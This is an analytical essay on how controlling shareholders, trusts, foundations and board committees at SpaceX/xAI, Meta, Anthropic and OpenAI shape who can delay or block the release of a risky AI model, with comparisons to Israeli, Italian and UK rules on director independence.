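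SpaceX's board found that Glein and Jurvetson meet the stricter federal test for audit committees, and it appointed Botha as an independent director. All three closely resemble the venture investor in the earlier example, who would probably have passed the same test.

Their experience has advantages. Glein has watched SpaceX for more than 16 years, which few outside directors could match, and investors in a company have a reason to want honest accounts. But like that investor, they may also hope for a place in Musk's next deal.

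The committee will have many conflicts to review. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025 and another $303 million in the first four months of 2026. Under SpaceX's policy, the committee must approve or reject any dealing of more than $120,000 with an insider, but some kinds of transaction, including pay arrangements for executives and directors, have advance approval.

Harrison, a Google executive, resigned from the board on November 4. He is the only director publicly known to have left since the listing. SpaceX said he had no disagreement with the company, and Musk said Harrison's job at Google's parent, Alphabet, created too many conflicts, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌高管哈里森辞去 SpaceX董事会职务* (2026). Harrison wasn't on the audit committee. Botha's arrival had raised the number of independent directors to six of nine, and Harrison's exit returned it to five of eight. Harrison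 held a Class B seat, so Musk can choose the replacement alone.

### No committee for AI safety

SpaceX's prospectus names only the audit committee and the pay and nominating committee, and gives neither a duty to oversee AI safety. The whole board oversees the company's major risks, while management assesses and handles them.

The audit committee comes closest, because it helps the board oversee compliance with laws and regulations. It could ask whether xAI had done legally required testing before a release. If no law required the testing, the committee would have no clear authority to ask for it.

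Nosek is the only outside director whose biography in the prospectus mentions a board seat at an AI laboratory. He was a director of DeepMind before Google bought it.

### Limits on lawsuits and shareholder proposals

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and its bylaws adopt several Texas rules that protect directors from lawsuits. A shareholder or group of shareholders must hold 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf, which was about $53 billion of stock at the offer price.

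Even a shareholder who can sue must overcome a presumption that the directors acted properly, and then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A director who carelessly approved an unsafe AI system would therefore be unlikely to be held liable.

Other disputes between shareholders and SpaceX, including claims under federal securities law, must go to the Texas Business Court. If a court refuses to send a case there, the case goes to arbitration in Houston. Only federal courts can hear some securities claims, so those claims seem the most likely to end in arbitration. Shareholders also give up jury trials, and they can't bring class actions unless SpaceX agrees. SpaceX warned in the prospectus that a court might refuse to enforce some of these terms.

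An investor can put a proposal to a SpaceX shareholder vote only after holding 3% of the voting shares, or $1 million worth, for six months. The investor must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Public shareholders and other insiders together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet this requirement without soliciting Musk. These requirements don't apply to nominating directors, but Musk's votes decide those elections.

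### What investors objected to

*Letter to SpaceX re* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026) raised the first major objections on May 13. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost are the New York City comptroller, the New York State comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's public pension fund, and together they oversee more than $1 trillion. They asked SpaceX to give every share one vote, or at least to end the extra votes within seven years. They also asked for a majority-independent board, fully independent committees, a separate chair, no forced arbitration and no 3% threshold for lawsuits.

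Their funds track stock indexes, so they expected to own SpaceX whether or not they liked its terms. This weakens the claim that every shareholder chose to accept Musk's control, although the funds would still get any discount in the share price.

Alphabet and the funds that Gracias manages each own more than the 3% threshold. The three officials, who wrote before SpaceX published its prospectus, had thought that probably only Musk could meet it. The additional holders are little comfort to other shareholders, because Gracias is a director and Alphabet had an executive on the board until November.

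The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter sent on June 9, made many of the same demands. The council, whose members manage about $5.2 trillion, wanted at least two-thirds of the board to be independent. By its own count, SpaceX met that target between Botha's appointment and Harrison's resignation, though the council defines independence more strictly than Nasdaq does. The council also wrote that Musk's voting power would rise to 88.4% after the offering, which appears to be a mistake for 84.4%.

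SpaceX's June 3 filing, made three weeks after the comptrollers' letter, still contained the main terms the comptrollers had criticized. The company argued in the filing that its takeover defenses would encourage bidders to negotiate with the board, and that its rules on lawsuits would make the application of Texas law more consistent. The board called its leadership structure "appropriate at this time" but gave no reason.

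Musk's admirers have a better defense, which is that he knows how to make SpaceX more valuable and outsiders would only get in his way. It is a version of the argument that founders need control to carry out a vision investors can't assess. Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, accept that belief for the sake of argument and give four reasons to worry anyway:

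- Someone who is good at creating value may still take too much of it. Musk could favor his other companies in deals with SpaceX, or award himself enormous pay.
- Musk was 54 at the time, and nobody knows how well he will run the company at 74 or who will inherit his votes.
- He could sell most of his shares and keep control.
- SpaceX promises not to remove Musk, but he makes no promise about how much time he will spend there.

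Bebchuk and Kastiel somewhat overstate Musk's freedom to take business opportunities presented to SpaceX. They write that he could take any of them, but the charter makes an exception for those that a director or officer receives "expressly and solely" in a SpaceX role. The audit committee must also review his deals with the company, though how much this protects SpaceX depends on three directors whom Musk can replace.

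The share counts strongly support the third point. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, and Musk needs only slightly more than that to elect five directors and block his own removal, so his 1.3 billion unearned shares would be enough. Once his 366-day ban on selling ends, he could sell every other share he votes, leaving him with no equity he had earned. As long as he stayed employed and kept the awards, he would still have 73% of the Class B votes and about 45% of the combined vote.

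### The committees on a Tesla merger

In October 2026 SpaceX and Tesla each said they had formed a special committee to consider closer ties. SpaceX's committee was to evaluate a combination, while Tesla described its committee's task more loosely as "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Musk called a merger a good idea, but Moon (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*, reports that he also said it wasn't certain.

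Five directors lead the merger talks between SpaceX and Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX与特斯拉合并谈判由五名董事牵头，估值与换股比例成关键* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. Botha and Glein represent SpaceX, and Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung represent Tesla. The companies consider the five free of direct financial conflicts in the deal, but all of them have long-standing ties to Musk. Denholm was on the committee that handled his 2018 pay at Tesla.

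SpaceX and Tesla were discussing an all-stock deal that could create a company worth as much as $3.5 trillion, and they hoped to complete it by the end of the year. Each company's committee has hired its own banks. The committees' hardest job is to decide how many SpaceX shares a Tesla share is worth.

Musk is on both sides of that question, since he owned about 20% of Tesla in November 2025 and has at least 40% of SpaceX. If the exchange rate shifted $100 billion from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, he would lose about $20 billion on his Tesla shares and gain at least $40 billion on his SpaceX shares. Tesla's committee therefore has more reason to resist him on price.

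SpaceX's committee has more reason to worry about voting power, because the company's charter allows it to issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. If Musk received Class B shares for his Tesla stake while everyone else received Class A, the merger would increase his voting power relative to theirs. No published terms specify which class he would receive.

Tesla's public shareholders have more power over a deal between the two companies than SpaceX's do. The deal needs the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). If Musk's 20% counts, he still needs more than a third of the remaining shares, and shares that don't vote count against the deal. At SpaceX he can win an ordinary shareholder vote alone. The comptrollers asked SpaceX to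 require a separate vote of unaffiliated shareholders on this kind of deal, and SpaceX's committee could still insist on one.

Tesla's shareholders reelected Denholm on December 3. As of that date, the two companies had not agreed on terms.

### If Musk wanted to release an unsafe model

Suppose xAI's own tests suggest that a new model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks, and Musk wants to release it the following week.

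SpaceX's audit committee could hire experts at the company's expense and ask management for the test results, but it could not order xAI to delay the release. If the release might break a law or create a large liability, the committee could raise this with the full board and insist that SpaceX disclose it properly to investors.

The pay and nominating committee could make safety a condition of future awards. Musk's two existing awards depend on SpaceX's market value and on projects in space, so delaying a release does not help him earn them and might make them harder to earn.

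The merger committees have a narrower task, but Tesla's committee might have the most practical influence. Tesla's shareholders would take on part of xAI's legal risks in a merger, so their committee could reasonably demand an outside safety review before agreeing on a price. That influence would last only until the deal closed or was abandoned.

The full board has more power than any of these committees. The five independent directors could outvote Musk, Shotwell and Gracias and order a delay. But they would need to learn about the problem in time, and Musk could start replacing them the same day. SEC rules on notice to shareholders might keep them in office for about three weeks, long enough for more testing but not for a lasting refusal. They couldn't dismiss Musk as chief executive in the meantime.

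They could also resign and tell the company why, which would require SpaceX to report the disagreement publicly. Regulators and customers would then know about the risk, though the model might already have been released.

### Meta

At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes in 2025, mostly through shares with ten votes each, but roughly 13.5% of the equity. The gap between his votes and his equity was more than 47 percentage points, compared with about 36 at SpaceX if all of Musk's unearned shares count as equity. Zuckerberg therefore bears a much smaller share of the losses from a bad decision than Musk does.

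Zuckerberg needs about 9.1% of Meta's equity to keep a majority of the votes, so he could sell only about a third of his stake before losing that majority. Musk, by contrast, can keep choosing most of SpaceX's board without holding a majority of the combined vote.

Meta has also made less use of the controlled-company exemption. In 2025 most of its directors were independent, as was every member of its committee on pay and nominations.

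Meta's audit and risk oversight committee has the broadest responsibility for the company's risks, so concerns about AI would naturally go to it. If it thought a model was unsafe, it could question management, hire its own experts and ask the board to delay the release. The board's independent directors could then outvote Zuckerberg and, unlike SpaceX's directors, could dismiss him as chief executive. Levine and colleagues singled out this difference when they called SpaceX's structure more restrictive than Meta's. Zuckerberg could still use his votes to replace the directors and return to the job.

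In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and agreed to create an independent privacy committee whose members could be removed only by a supermajority. Because the committee's job is privacy, it could object to a model that exposed users' private messages, but probably not to one that helped people write malware.

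## Anthropic and OpenAI: control through a trust or a foundation

A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. Unlike the founders who control SpaceX and Meta, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI can't on their own replace a director who objects to releasing an AI system.

### Anthropic's five share classes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, the company described five classes of common stock:

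| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, co-founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | Seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | Elects and removes most directors | No |
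| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees, fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Class A and Class F shareholders vote on the other three seats and on general matters such as shareholder proposals. The Class F share has 50.1% of that vote, so the co-founders win whenever they agree with each other. Anthropic warned in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

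The co-founders' voting power hardly depends on how much of the company they own. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each of the seven co-founders has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, so together they own about 10% of the equity. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with 2%, and each could give away as much as 98% without losing a say over the Class F share. They could therefore keep a majority of the votes with 0.2% of the company, whereas a founder with ten-vote shares needs 9.1%. Issuing new shares doesn't reduce the co-founders' 50.1% either.

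### How the co-founders cast their vote

The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC. Its first members are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in how the share's votes are cast.

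A majority of the founders who remain in the LLC must agree on a vote, so at first it takes four of the seven. If they can't agree, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Suppose three founders support a board candidate, three oppose the candidate and one abstains, while 70% of the Class A votes are in favor. The Class F votes also split 70 to 30, and the candidate wins with 70% of the total. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to Class A shareholders, who include the founders. Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under proxies they can't revoke (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), and those extra votes would matter most in a deadlock.

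The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. With exactly three left, two people could decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote. The founders can also give up the share ten years after the IPO, but they are not required to. Each founder can name a ranked list of successors, which Anthropic keeps confidential.

### Which holder makes Anthropic a controlled company

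Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, meaning one holder has more than half the votes for electing directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, attributes this status to the trust's power over the board. The trust fits Nasdaq's definition better than the Founder LLC does, because the trust elects four of the seven directors, while the founders' 50.1% applies only to the other three.

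The answer affects how long the exemption lasts. Class T has no expiration date, so Anthropic could remain a controlled company for decades after the founders' share ends. If its status depended on Class F instead, Anthropic would have a year to comply with the ordinary independence rules once the founders' share ended.

Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, which can challenge the trust. Her seat therefore matters more than a similar choice at SpaceX, where Musk's votes decide board elections whoever draws up the list of candidates.

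### The seat that decides the majority

One of the trust's four seats belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust fills this seat or removes its holder without cause, the nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The employees presumably vote through their Class E shares, which they lose if they join a competitor.

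The trust can therefore freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders. It needs consent from either the nominating committee or the employees to fill the seat that gives it a majority. The founders can't fill that seat themselves, but they could keep the trust's candidate out if the committee objected and the employees supported the objection. They could keep a sitting director in place the same way. Daniela Amodei has only one vote on the committee, so how easily the founders could start such a challenge depends on its other members.

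Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This seems right about control of the board majority. But the trust could still replace its other three directors at any time, and three determined directors can cause considerable difficulty on a board of seven.

An empty seat also deprives the trust of its board majority, and electing that majority is its main power. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by late October. For at least five months it had three directors on a board of six. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Without such a conflict, Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split the trust's directors from the rest.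 Boards rarely split along such lines, though, and one of the other three directors, Yasmin Razavi, is a partner at an investment firm and not a founder.

### Who sits on the committees and who can remove them

Anthropic had six directors in late October 2026:

| Director | Who decides the seat | Role on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Founders | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Founders | Chair; nominating committee |
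| Yasmin Razavi | Founders | Partner at Spark Capital |
| Reed Hastings | Trust | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Trust | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trust | Safety and risk committee |
| Vacant | Trust | |

Before the IPO, Anthropic's preferred shareholders elected Razavi to the board. The holder of the Class F share now decides who fills that seat, so the outside investors have lost the only seat they controlled.

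The safety and risk committee's two members are Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who later worked in the Trump White House. The founders can't vote either of them off the board, because only the trust can remove without cause the directors it elects. If one of them holds the designated seat, the trust would also need the agreement of the nominating committee or the staff to remove him.

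Their places on the committee are less secure, because a majority of the board can normally change the committee's membership. While one trust seat is empty, the other three directors could outvote the trust's three if the chief executive still breaks ties.

The Amodeis can't serve on Anthropic's audit committee because they are executives, which leaves Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan, Razavi and whoever fills the vacancy. The trust elects all of them except Razavi. As long as both Amodeis stay on the board, at least two of any three audit committee members will therefore be directors the trust elects. Musk, by contrast, can remove every member of SpaceX's audit committee.

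The trust's role in choosing these directors doesn't disqualify them under Rule 10A-3, any more than a founder's votes disqualify the directors they elect.

### Whether the safety committee can stop a release

Anthropic's safety and risk committee helps oversee the safety and security of its models, but other people decide whether to release them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that before each release, a staff group called the Frontier Red Team analyzes whether the model could help cyberattackers. Sharma also reports that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risks properly and whether its plan for the model is adequate.

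In this process, the committee can object and ask the full board to order a delay, which any board has the power to do, but it has no veto. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI program at the University of Texas School of Law, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions.

Anthropic might argue that a dangerous model adds relatively little risk because other companies' systems already pose much the same danger. If its case for releasing the model relies heavily on this argument, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This is the trust's most direct power over a product. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but according to Popular AI, Anthropic's prospectus says the trustees have no authority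 over daily management or strategy.

Suppose tests show a new model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer conclude that Anthropic's safeguards make the danger acceptable, they can release the model without asking the trust. If they admit the safeguards are weak but argue that rival models are just as dangerous, the trust can block the release. Whether the trust gets a vote depends on which argument the managers make, and managers in a hurry have a reason to prefer the first. Sharma asks who makes sure Anthropic gets the required approvals before it goes ahead.

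If the trustees thought management had chosen the wrong argument, they could ask their directors to intervene and replace any who refused. A board majority could then delay the model's release or dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But the trustees would first have to learn of the problem. They would also need all four of their seats filled with directors who agreed with them, or the support of a director the founders had elected. The trust is therefore better suited to correcting a pattern of bad decisions than to stopping a release planned for next week.

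### The case for the trust

Bebchuk and Hamdani's main objection is that independent directors at controlled companies need the controller's support to keep their seats. The trust solves much of this problem. Liddell and Narasimhan could oppose a release that all seven founders wanted, and neither the founders nor public shareholders could vote them out for it, no matter how much money the delay cost shareholders.

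The directors depend on the trustees, but the trustees have no financial reason to want an early release. They hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors, Anthropic (2026) said when it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, had joined the trust. In the earlier example of a release that earned $1 billion and caused $3 billion of harm, founders and public shareholders would both profit, but a trustee would gain nothing. Neither the exchanges' rules nor Delaware's tests are designed to provide this kind of independence.

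Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who give up revenue for safety therefore have a good defense if investors sue. The same duty also allows them to release a model they honestly think is worth the risk.

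### Doubts about the trustees

Existing trustees elect new ones, and each serves a one-year term. The founders therefore cannot vote trustees out, but they helped select the first trustees, who then began choosing their successors. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders' role could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trustees could also drop a dissenting colleague within a year by declining to reelect that person.

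One trustee, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee. But his successors know that such a job is possible, and Lin's point about controllers who reward cooperative directors with other positions applies equally to trustees. A ban on working for Anthropic for a few years after leaving the trust would address this with little downside.

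The trustees' expertise is another concern. In its prospectus, Anthropic described the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, an economist
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on defense technology

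None of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds may be enough for choosing directors, which takes judgment about people. They are a more serious weakness when the trust has to decide whether a risk report is right, because the trustees would have to rely on outside experts or on the staff who wrote the report.

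### Who can end or enforce the trust

The founders can't abolish the trust with their 50.1%. According to 凤凰网, the trust lasts until holders of 85% of the ordinary shares vote to end it, or until the trustees decide to step aside and the board approves. Holders of just over 15% could therefore block that vote. If it counts only Class A shares, the founders would hold more than 10 of those 15 percentage points until they give their shares away.

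Ordinary investors would struggle to make the trustees do their job. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement in court, an outside shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion before the IPO, so even if only half of the company's shares counted, 10% of them would be worth $75 billion. The trustees, Anthropic itself and the Founder LLC can also enforce the agreement, but all three might prefer to leave a passive trust alone.

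Once Class F disappears, Anthropic will switch to a staggered board with three-year terms. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. Ordinary shareholders would elect the whole board only if both Class F and Class T were gone.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and reorganized in October 2025. Its business is now a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the equity, but it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*. The wedge between its share of the votes for directors and its share of the equity is therefore 74 percentage points, far wider than Zuckerberg's at Meta. OpenAI's founders have no special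 share like Anthropic's Class F that would let them fill some of the board seats.

OpenAI is still private, but its reorganization should clear the way for an eventual IPO, according to Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor interviewed in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). If OpenAI listed with its current structure, it would almost certainly be a controlled company, because one organization chooses the whole board. Members of the foundation's board could probably sit on OpenAI's audit committee under Rule 10A-3's exception for directors of two related companies.

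### A safety committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. Its strongest power is to require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures, up to and including halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, dated October 27, provides for this power. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed OpenAI's reorganization, and both received commitments from OpenAI before agreeing not to oppose it.

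Bartlett told Route Fifty that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. OpenAI's committee can stop a release directly, which is more power than the safety committees at Anthropic, SpaceX or Meta are known to have. Anthropic's committee, for example, must persuade other people to stop a release.

OpenAI can release a model without the committee's approval. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can intervene, but if it hears about a problem too late or can't agree on what to do, the release goes ahead. Requiring the committee's approval would make management responsible for explaining the risks in time, though it would also make the committee a bottleneck for a company that releases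 models often.

OpenAI's directors also have clearer instructions than Anthropic's. When they make safety and security decisions, they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group which reviewed the 20 concessions OpenAI made to the two states, considers this the most important because it bars directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests in those decisions. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. The difference may be smaller in practice, since a director who wants to release a model can usually argue that the mission needs the revenue.

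California's attorney general is a party to the memorandum with OpenAI and could sue the company for breaking it, which may matter more than how the commitments are worded. The parties that Sharma lists as able to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement are all insiders or very large shareholders. The attorney general can insist that OpenAI's committee keep its power to halt releases, but can't easily make the committee use it.

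### Two boards with many of the same people

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. This weakens the foundation's power to remove company directors, because some of those voting would be judging themselves or close colleagues. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thought the settlement protected the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have given out grants.

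The overlap has some advantages. People who attend the company's board meetings hear about new models early, and a foundation whose directors knew nothing about the business would struggle to use its powers.

Delaware required a modest separation between the foundation's board and the company's. Within a year of the reorganization, at least two foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to be off the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, a sensible compromise because he gets the information without a company director's duties.

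Two separate directors can raise an objection but cannot control the foundation. If the board's other members wanted a less demanding committee, they could presumably change who served on it, as most boards can. The memorandum protects the committee's powers much more clearly than any particular member's place on it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board already had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, and no shareholder could vote its members out. On November 17 of that year, it fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Investors pressed for his return, and most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that had offered to hire them. Four days after the firing, OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

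OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and their own seats were secure, but they still lost the dispute. An AI developer depends on a fairly small number of skilled people who can quickly find work elsewhere. If nearly all of them leave, the board controls a company that can no longer do much, and a competitor may end up doing the same work with less oversight. Once the staff's threat to leave was credible, the directors had to choose between taking Altman back and losing most of what they were supposed to govern.

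OpenAI's board might have done better with a clearer explanation. Its public statement gave employees little reason to side with it against a chief executive whom they trusted and whose departure threatened the value of their shares. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if directors removed a chief executive over a specific danger and published their evidence.

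It is also better evidence about dismissing a leader than about delaying a product. Engineers who would quit over the loss of their chief executive might accept another two months of testing, especially if some of them had asked for it. OpenAI's safety committee can now order a delay without removing anybody, so its power may be easier to use than the old board's was. Investors would still object to an expensive delay, and a long one could turn into a fight over who runs the company.

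Anthropic's employee vote on the designated director gives the staff a formal role in such a fight. 凤凰网 notes that the structure seems to write into the rules the kind of power OpenAI's employees used in 2023. If the trust tried to change that director and the nominating committee objected, the trustees would learn before the change took effect whether they had the staff's support, and employees could resist without threatening to resign. But many employees own shares whose value depends on new models, and they may be loyal to the founders who hired them, so the trust could lose the vote even if it was right about the danger.

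## Rules that would make a committee independent of a controller

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation can protect directors from the chief executive, but few companies will create anything similar unless a law requires it. Several countries already limit a controller's power to choose directors, and other rules restrict the removal of directors or end a controller's extra votes after a set time. Nearly all of these rules exist to protect shareholders' money, so lawmakers could use the same methods in an AI safety law but would have to adapt them.

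### Giving public shareholders a say in appointments

Bebchuk and Hamdani want some board seats to go to "enhanced-independence" directors. Public shareholders would choose these directors, or at least strongly influence whether they join and stay on the board. In a 2017 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they give these directors a key role only in decisions where the controller has a conflict of interest.

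Suppose a founder has 60% of the votes and the law protects three of nine seats. If public shareholders elect those three directors, the founder has no say over them. If public shareholders have only a veto, the founder still proposes the candidates and can choose respectable people who dislike conflict. If public shareholders can renew a director's term over the founder's objection, a director who has turned down one of the founder's deals can keep the seat. The power over renewal may be the most valuable, because shareholders then have some record of the director's work to judge.

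Strampelli (2021), in *How to Enhance Directors’ Independence at Controlled Companies*, finds Bebchuk and Hamdani's case persuasive and extends it by comparing different countries' rules. Israel, Italy and the UK each use a different method:

| | Israel | Italy | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats covered | At least two outside directors | At least one director | All independent directors |
| Public shareholders' power | Veto at first, then power to renew | Elect from their own list | Veto that lasts about three months |
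| Usual term | Three years | Up to three years | One year |
| Can the controller remove the director early? | No | Yes, but may owe damages | Yes |

In Israel, an outside director needs a majority of all votes cast and normally a majority of the public shareholders' votes too, so at first the controller and the public shareholders can each block a candidate. After three years, a shareholder with 1% of the votes can renominate the director, and public shareholders can approve another term without the controller's support. A director can serve three terms in all. Bebchuk and Hamdani helped reform Israeli law along these lines, so they are not neutral judges of it.

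Italy uses slate voting, in which shareholders with a minimum stake can propose a list of candidates. At least one seat must go to the most popular list that has no ties to the winning one. If the founder's list gets 60% of the vote and a list from a group of funds gets 25%, the funds still elect a director. That director can ask questions and see board papers but can't outvote the founder's directors. A 2024 law ordered a revision of the code that contains these rules, so the details may have changed.

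Italian companies also usually have a separate board of statutory auditors, who check that directors obey the law. At listed companies, an auditor elected by minority shareholders chairs this board. Shareholders can remove an auditor only for cause and with a court's approval. This arrangement is closer to what a safety committee would need than the single board seat is.

When someone holds 30% or more of the votes in a UK listed company, the Financial Conduct Authority's *UKLR 6.2 Requirements with continuing application* requires both the shareholders as a whole and the independent shareholders, voting separately, to approve the election of an independent director. If the independent shareholders refuse, the company can hold a second vote between 90 and 120 days later. That vote doesn't need their separate approval, so the controller's votes can be enough to elect the director.

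The retailer Sports Direct showed the limits of this rule, which made investors' anger public but did not give them the final decision. Its founder, Mike Ashley, held about 55% of the shares. Most of the independent votes went against the chairman, Keith Hellawell, in September 2016 and again in January 2017, when Ashley's votes kept him in office. He stayed until 2018.

Most boardroom disagreements stay private, so it is harder to find out how directors chosen in these ways behave. In their Israeli study, Fried and colleagues found that giving public shareholders a veto reduced controllers' pay, but they tested votes on transactions, so the result is only indirect evidence about directors.

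### Protecting members from removal

A founder who can remove directors without cause could remove a director the day after public shareholders elected them. Delaware lets a company prevent this with a staggered board, and a law could also protect particular seats from removal without cause. The law would have to define cause narrowly, because a definition that included damaging the company's commercial interests would cover almost any delay to a product.

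A rule that allows removal only for cause protects a director only until their term ends. A nonrenewable six-year term would stop the founder from rewarding or punishing a director by granting or refusing reappointment. The committee would lose experienced members, however. The founder could also still offer a cooperative director a job later, so the law would need to ban such jobs for a few years after the term.

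Meta's privacy committee already has special protection against the removal of its members. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which followed the privacy settlement with Facebook, required the company to write into its charter that shareholders need two-thirds of all the votes to remove a member for good-faith committee work, or to use another reason as a pretext for doing so. The order lasts at least 20 years, and the company can't change this clause while it is in force.

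Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025, so to reach a two-thirds supermajority he would need almost 6 percentage points more, or about 15% of everyone else's votes. The same threshold would not constrain Musk at SpaceX, where he has more than 80% of the votes. A law with a fixed supermajority would therefore protect committees from some founders but not from the most powerful ones. A separate vote of public shareholders, or removal only for cause, would work at both companies.

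The FTC order also limits the board's power to take members off the committee while leaving them as directors. Facebook's board can't appoint or remove a privacy committee member unless an independent nominating committee recommends it. The company needs the privacy committee's approval to hire or dismiss the outside assessor of its privacy program, who meets with the committee every quarter without management present.

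The removal clause doesn't cover the annual election, so Zuckerberg could still vote for someone else when a member's term ends. It also doesn't protect the nominating committee's own members, so he could replace them first.

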